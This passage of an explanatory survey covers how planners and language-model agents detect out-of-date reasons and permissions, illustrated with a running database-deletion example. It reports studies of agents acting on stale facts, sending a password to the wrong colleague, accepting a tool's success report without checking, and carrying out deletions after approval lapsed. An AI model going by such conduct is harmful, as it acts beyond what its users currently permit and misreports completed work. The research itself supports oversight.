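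### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

A causal link covers a fact that the chosen plan needs. The justification for an action also includes a comparison with the alternatives, and this can change while every step of the plan remains possible. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, therefore had a planner watch the facts behind its choices as well. Whenever the planner makes a decision, it creates monitors for the facts that influenced it, including facts that counted against the options it rejected. It ignores all other changes. When a monitored fact changes, the monitor suggests one or more responses:

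| Monitored fact | Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the plan relies on and the planner could restore | Becomes false | Add steps to restore it, or switch plans |
| A condition that the plan relies on and the planner can't control, such as the weather | Becomes false | Switch plans |
| A condition that some steps were going to bring about | Becomes true without them | Cut those steps |
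| The set of objects that the plan must deal with | Grows or shrinks | Add or cut steps |
| A condition that made another plan less attractive | Changes in that plan's favour | Consider switching |

Step 3 would trigger a monitor on the set of records with duplicates, because the number of listed records in that set falls from 1,200 to 1,110. The monitor would suggest cutting 90 deletions, which is right for 60 of them but wrong for the 30 with erasure requests. Veloso and colleagues allow for this kind of case by requiring the planner to check that a part of the plan serves no other purpose before cutting it. A monitor therefore triggers a decision and withdraws nothing by itself. When they wrote the paper, they were still developing methods for making that decision.

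Their experiments were small. In an artificial problem, the planner had to build a chain of up to 30 main steps. After 0, 10 or 20 rounds of planning, two facts became true that allowed a much shorter solution. With monitoring, the planner detected the change and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In another test, a condition that the planner couldn't restore became false. The planner switched to a valid alternative when it had monitoring but produced faulty plans when it didn't. The results show that the method works when the planner has a complete formal description of its actions. All the changes occurred during planning, so the experiments didn't test an agent that had already carried out part of its plan.

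Fritz and McIlraith addressed that later stage by extending the test of whether a plan is still valid to also check whether it is still the best one. The program needs the facts that determine the cost of the current plan and its alternatives, so that it can re-evaluate only the comparisons that a change affects.

Suppose the database agent deletes the 1,110 records one at a time, at one per second, because this takes 18.5 minutes and a bulk job would take 25, including the wait in a queue. After 300 deletions the queue clears. A bulk job would now take 5 minutes, while deleting the remaining 810 records one at a time would take 13.5. Every premise about duplicates is still true and the old plan still works, but the agent can no longer justify it as the faster option. Borrajo and Veloso object that monitoring for optimality requires starting with an optimal plan, which is unrealistic for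 many robots. A language-model agent has the same difficulty if it never compared its plan with any alternative.

### Withdrawing a whole subtask

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011) describes a coarser approach called Dynamic Hierarchical Justification. The paper uses Soar, a system for building agents that divide a task into subtasks, each with its own memory. In one subtask, for instance, a simulated fighter pilot may count friendly and enemy aircraft to choose between an offensive and a defensive attack. If an enemy aircraft then flees, the stored count is wrong, and the pilot may continue with the wrong attack.

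Soar already kept a list of the higher-level facts that had led it to start a subtask, and ended the subtask if one of them changed. But the list didn't change after the subtask started. Wray and Laird's version adds to the list whenever reasoning inside the subtask uses another higher-level fact. If any fact on the list changes, the system deletes the subtask, its conclusions, and any subtasks below it. The agent then starts again from the current state.

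A more precise method would delete less, but it was too slow. Members of the Soar group had built a version that tracked the support for each stored assumption separately. In a flight simulator, it took at least twice as long as the original, and its memory use kept growing.

Wray and Laird compared their dynamic lists with Soar's fixed ones in two settings. In one, the agent built a tower of three blocks from each of 981 starting positions. In the other, two simulated pilots, a leader and a wingman, flew a ten-minute patrol about 50 times with each version.

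| Average result | Fixed list | Dynamic list |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: rules the agent needed | 188 | 175 |
| Blocks: decisions per tower | 87.1 | 141.1 |
| Blocks: computing time | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Patrol: rules the agents needed | 591 | 539 |
| Patrol: leader's computing time | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Patrol: wingman's computing time | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |
| Patrol: delay before launching a missile | 0.27 s | 0.95 s |

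The agents needed fewer rules because designers no longer had to anticipate every change that could invalidate a conclusion. The blocks agent made 62% more decisions because it kept restarting subtasks, and restarts also contributed to the slower missile launch. Wray and Laird attribute much of the wingman's large gain to a redesign that stopped the wingman from issuing the same steering command twice, so the gain isn't solely due to withdrawing outdated conclusions.

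The blocks agents also faced a change their designers hadn't foreseen. As each agent was about to put a block down, another block appeared in the space below it. The agent with the fixed list failed, while the one with the dynamic list dropped the subtask and chose a new action.

When a fact is withdrawn, this method can't distinguish a conclusion that has lost its justification from one that has gained another. If a conclusion first rests on facts $A$, $B$ and $C$, and later also on $C$, $D$ and $E$, the system puts all five on one list. When $A$ becomes false, the system deletes the subtask even though $C$, $D$ and $E$ still support the conclusion, and the agent has to derive the conclusion again. In the database example, losing a single duplicate would cancel the entire batch of 1,200 deletions. Restarting with a new search would give the right list of 1,110 duplicates, but it would repeat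 the work.

When the system deletes a reason, the agent also loses its record of having held it. Wray and Laird note that an agent can't store a lasting memory inside a subtask. It has to keep the memory at the top level of the task, where the system never withdraws anything automatically, and designers have to write rules for updating it. To explain how its reasons have changed, an agent needs both storage that the system clears automatically and storage that lasts, so that it can stop acting on "record 17 has a duplicate" and still remember having believed it.

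### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and sometimes money. Wray and Laird cite experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better in stable environments, while agents that reconsidered before every step did better in fast-changing ones. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, turns the choice into a calculation for each premise. Let $p$ be the probability that the premise has failed, $v_k$ the value of the best plan if the agent learns of the failure before acting, $v_f$ the value if it acts first and has to recover, and $c$ the cost of a check. With a perfectly reliable check just before the action, checking is worthwhile if

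$$p\,(v_k - v_f) > c.$$

One of Boutilier's test problems has three steps, and each step's premise has a 1% chance of failing at each stage. If the third premise held at the start, the probability that it has failed by the third step is $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. If it has failed, an agent that learns this before acting has a plan worth 4, compared with 2 if it acts first. The expected gain from a check is therefore about $0.02 \times 2 = 0.04$, but checking lowers the plan's value by 0.7. The agent should skip the check unless it has reason to put the probability of failure above 35%.

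Checking is more worthwhile when deletions are permanent, because the agent can't undo a mistake. Suppose that wrongly deleting a customer's only record counts as a loss of 100 and checking one record counts as a loss of 1. The agent should keep 60 of the 1,200 listed records, or 5%, so each check prevents an average loss of $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. A single search that covers all the records is even more worthwhile, since it prevents 60 mistakes at once.

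The calculation leaves out the 30 records with erasure requests. If the agent already knows about the requests, it should delete these records whether or not their duplicates still exist, so learning that the duplicates are gone has little value for choosing an action. But without that information, the agent will give a false reason for deleting the records. An agent that checks only what could change its next action will therefore check too little to explain that action correctly.

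Deciding when to check a premise is harder than deciding whether to check it. An early warning leaves the agent more options, but a premise that holds early may fail later, and the value of checking now depends on whether the agent will check again. Boutilier also allows for checks that give wrong answers. Solving the three-step problem exactly took 2.7 hours of computing. Treating each premise separately and combining the answers took under 6 seconds and came within 5% of the best possible value on average, though it fell about 17% short in the worst case. When every premise was at least 90% likely to hold, all of this faster method's decisions were optimal.

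These results assume that premises fail independently and that something other than the agent causes the failures. Neither assumption holds for the database agent, whose own third step removed 90 duplicates together. An agent that assumed a small, constant failure rate would have little reason to search again. Boutilier calls handling connected failures an important extension. For an agent that changes its own surroundings, a sensible first version would raise a premise's estimated probability of failure after any of the agent's actions that could have affected it.

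### Premises that nobody recorded

All these methods test only the facts that a person or program has entered. If the outlist for "record 17 has a duplicate" mentions the removal of record 905 but not its merger with another customer's record, the system will keep the belief after a merger. Wray and Laird met this problem in their larger flight simulations, where pilots had more than 450 subtasks. Designers often couldn't list all the conditions under which an agent should drop an assumption, and agents failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce.

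Automatic recording helps with facts that pass through the system's own reasoning. It doesn't help with premises the designers took for granted, such as that the two records in a pair belong to the same person, or with changes the system hasn't detected. If an employee deletes a duplicate through other software, the stored links won't reflect the deletion until the agent reads the database again.

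### Records for language-model agents

The basic loop of a language-model agent has no separate place to record which reasons depend on which earlier steps. The model may write "these are duplicates" in its reasoning trace, but nothing in the loop links that sentence to 1,200 search results or rechecks it when one of those results becomes outdated. A developer has to build this tracking around the model.

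For the database agent, a small table would be enough if it were stored outside the context window, where compaction wouldn't erase it. Each planned deletion would have a row with the record's number, its duplicate's number, the step at which the agent last read both, and any other reason for the deletion. When the removal tool returned its list at step 3, ordinary code could look up each number in the table and flag 90 rows. Before step 4, the same code could let 1,110 deletions through, mark 30 as having a new reason, and stop 60. This check wouldn't depend on the model detecting the change.

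The example is easy to record because the search tool returns its results in pairs that code can copy. But many premises, such as a judgement that nobody still uses a file, appear only in the model's reasoning. A developer can ask the model to list them, though the list is a self-report, like the trace itself. Code or a person can check whether each listed premise is true, but a premise missing from the list goes unchecked.

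*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a broader system of this kind. The software around the model keeps the authoritative version of the state and gives the model a limited view of it. The model proposes actions, a simulator or sandbox predicts their consequences, and evaluators discard the worse options. Only the surrounding software can carry out an action, and it then compares the result with the prediction. The design also includes validators, an audit trail and ways to undo or compensate for an action. When the system recovers from an error, it has to restore the model's context and memory as well as the stored data. Otherwise the model would base its next proposal on outdated text.

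In this design, the validators could consult a table of premises before step 4. The proposal is a conceptual framework with a research agenda, posted in August 2026 without peer review, and it reports no experimental results. The measurements from Soar and the planning programs don't show how well the design would work for a language-model agent, because those programs stored their facts in a formal language that made each dependency easy to trace. A language-model agent first has to translate its reasons into such a form, and a translation error would carry over into every later check.

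## Whether language models notice that their reasons have gone out of date

Unless a developer adds a table of premises or a set of monitors, only the model can notice that a later event has made one of its reasons out of date. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested how well two small models do this on a task where the right action depends on a state that keeps changing.

### Reasoning written now and reasoning kept from earlier

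The agent works in a simulated file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

At the start, the agent sees which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands in each episode, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next observation names the file but doesn't give the new value, so an agent that reads "TOGGLED the lock on beta.log" has to know whether beta.log was locked before to tell whether it is locked now. The full history of commands and observations stays in the context, so the agent can always work out the current locks from it. The agent can also use a turn to check one file.

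The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can either write reasoning before a command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi switched this on and off, and separately varied how much of the agent's earlier replies stayed in the context. This let them compare the benefit of reasoning at the current step with the benefit of having old reasoning to read. They counted rule-breaking commands as a share of all attempts to move or delete a file that was still waiting in the log folder:

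| Reasoning at the current step | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Commands, notes and full reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, reasoning at each step lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Keeping it helped more in episodes of sixteen turns and seven toggles, where the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.7%.

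Most of the errors in the first row occurred when the agent had a correct, current fact in its context, so the row doesn't measure how often an agent misses a change. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last written value for the file was "locked" and no toggle had followed, but the agent moved the file anyway. These errors began only after the first toggle, so the announcements may disturb the use of facts that haven't changed, though the experiment didn't test this. The table shows that reasoning helps an agent apply a rule, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it helps an agent notice a change.

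### When a change makes a note wrong

For that test, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for moments when an earlier reply had correctly stated whether a file was locked, for example "beta.log is unlocked", and nothing had changed the lock since. They ran the next step from each moment twice, once with a current observation announcing a toggle of that file's lock, which made the earlier statement out of date, and once without that announcement. They used 150 of these moments for each model, and the toggle locked the file in half of them and unlocked it in the other half.

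Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases. It moved the same file in 36 of 75 cases when there was no toggle and the move was allowed, so the announcement made little difference. With the notes removed from the context, it moved the newly locked file in only 10 cases. Notes were useful as long as they were correct. When the note said that a file was locked and it still was, the agent moved the file in 3 of 75 cases, compared with 19 without notes.

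The authors summarise the response to a toggle as update sensitivity. For case $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the agent moves the file and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the toggle unlocks the file and $-1$ if it locks it. Over $n$ cases,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\left(m_i^{\text{toggle}} - m_i^{\text{no toggle}}\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the agent's choice always follows the new lock, and 0 means no net response. For Qwen3-8B with its notes in the context, the counts were:

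| | Moves after a toggle that locks the file (of 75) | Moves after a toggle that unlocks it (of 75) | Update sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current reasoning | 36 without the toggle, 31 with it | 3 without, 9 with | $(5 + 6)/150 \approx 0.07$ |
| Current reasoning | 52 without, 21 with | 0 without, 19 with | $(31 + 19)/150 \approx 0.33$ |

Current reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-9B, whose sensitivity rose from 0.11 to 0.31. A sensible agent may score well below 1 because it can check the file or deal with another one first. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the newly locked file once in 75 cases and checked its lock in 36. After a toggle that unlocked the file, it checked the lock in 22 cases and moved the file in 8. These checks don't raise the score, although checking is reasonable when the announcement omits the new value.

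Even when it reasoned, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One author read all 21 reasoning traces. In every case, the background job had toggled the same file before, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was now unlocked. In eleven traces, the model mentioned that the job had toggled the file "again", so it had registered the event but worked out its effect incorrectly. In the other ten, it didn't clearly separate the new toggle from the earlier one.

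In a follow-up test, each announcement was labelled with the command it followed, and the model was told that each line described a separate event. When both versions were run again, this change cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75. The labels gave no clear benefit when the model didn't reason.

### Having the right facts and acting on them

In Mouseli and Moayedi's test on 400 saved histories, showing the model the current state reduced rule-breaking attempts, but by less than the model's own reasoning did. The state was given as an accurate table of every file's lock and location, placed just before the command. The table lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking attempts from 49% to 32%, while reasoning lowered it to 6%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 40% to 16% with the table and to 4% with reasoning.

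The table also made Qwen3-8B act more and check less. It attempted 101 moves or deletions instead of 43 and checked files 18 times instead of 155, so its rule-breaking commands rose from 21 to 32. This is a reason to have ordinary code block the database agent's 60 wrong deletions, because a small model that answers directly might see an accurate list of lost duplicates and delete the records anyway.

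The content of the reasoning also matters, since filler of the same length gave no benefit. Another test examined how closely the action follows the reasoning, using pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. Each model wrote reasoning for both versions, and the two texts were then swapped. Neither model ever moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. Given the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as they moved the file when it really was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

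Another test changed only the sentences about whether the file was locked. The agent's choice to move the file or leave it changed in only one pair. In one edited trace, the list of locks described alpha.log as unlocked, but the conclusion still included it among the files to leave alone, and the agent left it alone. Correcting a premise in an old plan may therefore have little effect unless the model also reworks the plan.

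The models differed when the lock on the file in the swapped histories had changed once since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed whatever reasoning it was given, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the wrong text and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 98 of 303 pairs without reasoning and in 7 with it. But it moved the unlocked file about as rarely with reasoning (12 pairs) as without (13), and swapping the reasoning text changed little. Reasoning seems to have made this model more cautious about a file whose lock had changed, without helping it work out which files it could move.

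A user who suspects that something has changed might ask the model directly. One experiment tested this with the question "Is this file currently locked?" and measured how well the models' answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last written value was still current. When toggles had made that value wrong, it scored 0.28, which is worse than chance because the model tended to repeat the old value. Its own reasoning raised this to 0.77, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning. A quick answer can therefore be least reliable when something has changed, which is when the user has most reason to ask.

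Both models are small and come from one developer, and the task is a toy. Larger models may need explicit reasoning less. Within the Qwen3 family, explicit reasoning lowered rule-breaking by 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.5 points at 14 billion. In the stale-note test, the researchers themselves inserted most of the announcements into saved histories.

The largest difference from the database example is that a background process toggled the locks, and an observation reported each toggle. The database agent removes the duplicates itself, and no tool result states that record 17 has lost its duplicate. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios about an agent's long-term memory, calls this an implicit conflict, meaning that a later observation makes a stored belief wrong without explicitly contradicting it. The benchmark separately tests whether a model can detect that the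 belief is outdated, reject a question that assumes it is still true, and act on the new facts unprompted, so an agent could pass the first test and fail the third.

### Changes that come from the agent's own actions

An agent knows which commands it has issued, which should give it an advantage with changes it makes itself, but it may not know what those commands did. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents immediately after an action that had no effect.

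They ran agents on simulated web and office tasks and saved everything the model could see at a critical step. In the office tasks, they picked steps at which the agent switched from one colleague's chat window to another's. They then replaced the observation after the switch with the one from before it, so that the switch appeared to have failed. Each model received the same frozen history and chose the next action. A second language model scored the response:

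- 2 if the agent recognised that the last action had done nothing and adjusted
- 1 if it responded suitably without mentioning the failure
- 0 if it carried on as though the action had worked

In one case, an agent had to tell several employees that their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the page still showed the chat with Mike. The agent assumed that the chat had changed and sent Mark's password to Mike. Its reason for sending the message was that Mark would read it, which depended on the right chat being open.

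Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring 0 in 20.5% of these cases. The figure was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for GPT-4o, and 56.4% for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. These models are now old. The researchers chose moments likely to cause errors, so the rates don't show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. In a sample of 160 responses from across the benchmark, the scoring model's scores matched those of human annotators 75.6% of the time. Some low scores may also reflect a different failure, because Zhang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when an agent notices the problem but then invents the information it should have requested.

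The benchmark also includes histories in which the environment explicitly reported an error. Eleven of the thirteen models scored zero less often on these than on cases where the page merely stayed the same. The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents are better at responding to an error message than at inferring a failure from an unchanged page.

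*Aegis* (2025) builds on a similar idea. When a tool call changes the agent's position in an environment, the tool's reply also states the new position, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long series of moves. A removal tool could do the same for the database agent by replying "90 of these records were the duplicates of records on your deletion list", if it had access to the list. The file-lock results suggest that such a reply would help most if the model then reasoned about it.

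In the password case, the agent believed the state had changed when it had not. The database agent did remove the records, but it overlooked one of the consequences. This second kind of mistake is probably harder to detect. An agent that has tried to open a chat window knows what to look for on the page, while an agent that has removed inactive records has no particular reason to check its list of duplicates.

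*STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment for agents in which conditions change partway through a task, comes closer to this. Its failure analysis describes some agents that keep trying a blocked route after the environment has changed, and others that respond to the change but don't check the result. One agent successfully reallocated resources but never checked whether they now met the full demand, and they didn't. The tool had reported success, and the agent took this to mean that it had completed the task.

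An agent can avoid some of these problems by looking ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts, where each choice determined what the agent could reach next. When the agent picked whichever next step looked best, it rarely recovered from an early mistake. Keeping several paths open delayed the first mistake but didn't prevent it. When the agent simulated the steps that would follow each choice, it made its first mistake later and recovered more often.

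The facts in the network never changed, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models notice outdated reasons. It does show that comparing a step with the ones planned after it is useful, as a planner does when it checks for threats to a causal link.

### When the evidence has left the context

In the file-lock task, a model that failed to notice a change still had all the evidence. Agents on long tasks often lose some of it because the software around them summarises the history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries lose, using four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that were much stronger than the two Qwen models.

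In one benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program from a working copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a summary replaces the history, a rule stays in the context only if the summary repeats it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

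Task scores often did not reflect this. For the two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores stayed about the same when the software summarised the conversation much earlier and therefore more often. Salle and colleagues explain that these benchmarks have a fixed goal and that the agent's progress is saved on disk, so it can recover most of what it needs from its own files. The agent can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

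The database agent can likewise search again for duplicates, but the database contains no record of what the user said. The summary "1,200 duplicates found, user approved deletion" omits that the user approved the deletion because the records were duplicates, so it doesn't show that the approval was limited to duplicates.

Losing the agent's own reasoning had less consistent effects. When the software removed earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't fall. Saving the complete history to a file, with a note saying where to find it, didn't improve any of the three models' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. So storing old evidence isn't enough to make an agent use it well. The test used only three papers, with two runs per paper in each set-up. The results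 also concern rules and overall scores, so they don't show how often a summary loses the particular fact that a later action depends on.

A summary can also keep a claim but obscure how well supported it is. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, summarised their history partway through, and tested whether an agent could finish the task from the summary. Agents were more likely to stop early when the summary presented tentative evidence as settled or left out progress they had made. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) identifies a related problem in the instructions that agent software gives for writing summaries. Of 29 such instructions in widely used systems, most call for decisions and next steps. Once the summary has replaced the history, the agent can't distinguish plans made up by the summarising model from facts established by the environment.

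*Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes splitting each summary into separate entries, looking for evidence for each in the history, and removing the entries without support. This would catch an invented plan but could easily miss a stale fact, because the search at step 1 did find 1,200 duplicates. To catch the stale fact, the check would also have to look for later evidence against each entry before the result of step 3 disappeared from the history.

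### Auditing the reasoning before acting

Since current reasoning helps so much, an obvious next step is to have the agent check that reasoning before it acts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a method for this called SAVeR. It works as follows:

1. The model writes four lines of reasoning about the same problem, each under different instructions, such as to start from assumptions or to start from evidence.
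2. The system selects two that are of good quality and differ in structure, so that both are less likely to contain the same mistake.
3. An auditor, which is also a language model, marks steps that lack support. It classifies each fault as one of six types, including a missing assumption, an invalid precondition and a contradiction, and states what would count as fixing it.
4. The model rewrites only the faulty steps. The audit and repair repeat up to ten times, until the auditor finds no more faults.
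5. The agent acts on the better of the two repaired versions and stores it in memory.

Yuan and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the available evidence supports each step. This differs from the question of whether an explanation names what in fact led the agent to act. They tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several documents, using models with three to eight billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, one of these question sets, the results were:

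| Method | Faults per line of reasoning | Reasoning with no faults | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 1.98 | 24.89% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 1.33 | 36.74% | 43.1% |
| SAVeR without repair | 1.56 | 33.68% | 44.0% |
| SAVeR | 0.37 | 81.36% | 43.7% |

The last two rows show that correct answers are a poor guide to the reasoning behind them. Repair removed about three quarters of the faults and left accuracy almost unchanged. But the fault counts favour SAVeR, because the researchers scored every method with the same audit procedure that SAVeR uses to correct itself. Any error the audit can't detect would therefore be left unrepaired and uncounted. The audits also add overhead, and the system can't check simple steps less thoroughly than difficult ones.

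The documents in these tests never changed. The auditor judges each step against the task, the earlier reasoning and the evidence that the agent can access, so it has no independent view of the state. If the results of steps 1 and 3 were both in the context, a good auditor could compare them and mark "record 17 has a duplicate" as a contradiction. If only the one-line summary remained, the same claim would appear supported, and the deletion would pass. The audit could catch the error only if it included a new search of the database.

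## Whether an earlier permission still covers a later action

A new search would show the agent which records still have duplicates, but not whether it may still delete them. That depends on what the user approved and whether the approval still applies. An approval can end even if nothing about the records changes, or remain in force after the facts it assumed have changed.

Suppose that after step 3 the user writes, "Don't delete any more records until the auditors have finished." The 1,110 duplicates are still there, so a database search would show no problem, but the agent no longer has permission to delete them. If the user enters the instruction in the company's approval system instead of telling the agent, the agent's context doesn't change either.

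In the original example the user hasn't withdrawn the approval, but 90 of the records have lost the duplicates that were the reason for it. The natural reading is that the approval covers a listed record only while it has a duplicate, because the agent compiled the list to identify duplicates and the user approved it for that reason. One could argue instead that the user approved the list itself, which includes all 90. If a user said, "Delete these 1,200, whatever you find out later," the agent would have permission to delete the 60 only copies, though doing so would still defeat the goal of keeping one record for each customer.

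The agent's technical access doesn't settle whether an earlier permission still covers a deletion, because the deletion tool accepts any existing record. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that it may perform that action for that person. After reviewing 89 sources, they argue that software should decide whether to permit each tool call instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start.

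### What a current permission consists of

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a single-author preprint, sets out what such a decision has to check. He calls his rule commit-time authorization. A system commits an action when it makes the effect lasting, for example when the database carries out a deletion. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must permit the exact effect. His justifications cover only permission and what it depends on, so they leave out whether the action is the best one available. Each has five parts:

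| Part | What must be true at the moment of commitment | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with the authority has approved this effect and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The user's approval from step 2 still stands |
| Current premises | The facts that the approval depends on are still true | The record still has a duplicate |
| Finished dependencies | Anything that had to happen first has happened | If the company requires a backup before permanent deletions, the backup is complete |
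| Match with the exact effect | The request has the same target, operation and content as the approved action | The record number in the tool call is on the approved list |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run that is carrying out the action | The company hasn't stopped this run and started another |

Every policy must require a grant and a match. The other three parts are optional, because some actions don't depend on outside facts or earlier steps. Details in the request, such as a record number, belong to the match, and facts about the world that the approval depends on are premises. If an agent has approval to delete record 17 because a duplicate exists, deleting record 71 fails on the match, and deleting record 17 after the duplicate is gone fails on a premise.

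### Why all the parts must belong to one approval

Different services often hold the evidence for these parts. One stores approvals, another stores the data, and a third keeps track of which runs are active. It is tempting to ask each service whether its part is in order and to go ahead if they all answer yes. Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show how this can produce a permission that nobody gave:

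1. The ticket is at version 7, and its owner gives approval 3 for a change to it.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change to version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4, but approval 3 remains live.

| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was for | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

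A program that checks the grant and the premise separately finds a grant still in force in approval 3 and a current premise in approval 4, so it allows the change. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but the owner revoked approval 4, which was the only approval for version 8.

The mistake lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let $C$ be the set of available justifications, and let $x$ be the current state together with the exact effect that the agent proposes. Commit-time authorization requires

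$$\exists J \in C\ \ \forall p:\ \text{part } p \text{ of } J \text{ holds in } x,$$

which means that a single justification $J$ must have every part in order. The separate checks establish only

$$\forall p\ \ \exists J \in C:\ \text{part } p \text{ of } J \text{ holds in } x,$$

which lets each part come from a different justification. Santos-Grueiro closes the gap by having each service sign its evidence together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. The program then rejects any mixture. This doesn't block a change that someone has properly approved. If approval 4 were still live, its own grant and premise would pass together.

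The same mistake could happen with the 30 customers who asked the company to erase their data. Suppose the company suspends the policy that lets the agent handle such requests. The user's approval is still in effect, but it covers only duplicates. The customers' requests are also still open, but the agent was allowed to handle them only under the suspended policy. If the agent used a checklist that required only a current approval and a valid reason to delete, it would find one of each and conclude that it could delete all 30 records, although neither the user nor the company now permits it.

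### One stale approval or no approval left

Several justifications can permit the same action, so losing one doesn't always mean losing permission. Let $V(x, J)$ mean that every part of $J$ holds in $x$, and let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the situation when the agent prepares the request and when the system commits it. At least one justification has gone stale if

$$\exists J \in C:\ V(x_0, J) \wedge \neg V(x_1, J).$$

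The action has lost all its permission if

$$\big(\exists J \in C:\ V(x_0, J)\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\big(\exists J \in C:\ V(x_1, J)\big).$$

If an agent loses all permission for an action, at least one justification that used to be valid has gone stale. But a justification can go stale without the agent losing all permission, because another may still be valid. This distinction resembles the one between a replaced justification and a lost one, but applies only to permission.

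They also determine whether the approval from step 2 covers any of the 90 records whose duplicates are gone. If the approval required a duplicate to exist, it covers none of them. The agent may then still delete 30 of the records, because the customer's request and the company's erasure policy are enough to justify those deletions without the approval. It has no permission to delete the other 60. Santos-Grueiro has the system record which justification it used, so here it would record the erasure policy, not the user's approval, as the basis for the 30 deletions.

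An action can also lack permission because no approval ever covered it, rather than because an earlier approval stopped applying. This happens if the agent deletes a record that was never on the list.

### Checking at the last possible moment

Even a complete check can go out of date, because the user may withdraw approval after the agent confirms it is still valid but before the database acts. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the component that makes the change to check permission in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. A single service can do this by locking the approval and the record until both the check and the change are done.

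This is harder when the approvals and the records are in different services. For this case, his design has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact effect. The database uses up the reservation as it makes the change. But withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. In one test, the service issued a reservation at clock tick 10, set to expire at tick 12, and the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12 but not at tick 13. A shorter expiry time reduces how long a reservation can outlast a withdrawal, but slow systems then miss the deadline. On a desktop computer with sixteen workers sharing one client program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds.

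The process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and using the software instead of a simpler direct check added less than one millisecond on average.

In some products, only the software around the model can check whether an earlier permission still covers an action. LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows a person the proposed action, waits for approval and then runs the tool without rereading the state or the approval policy. The model gets no turn in between. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the facts during that gap in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. A more careful model would not have prevented them. With Santos-Grueiro's check in place, the software refused all 28.

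### Failures in released products

To see whether such problems occur outside a laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about three agent products, all for faults the developers have since fixed. In twelve, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, a user might approve a command in one folder, and the product would run it in another. In the other five, the approval covered the action at first, but the product still relied on it after something changed, such as when someone rewrote a script the user had approved.

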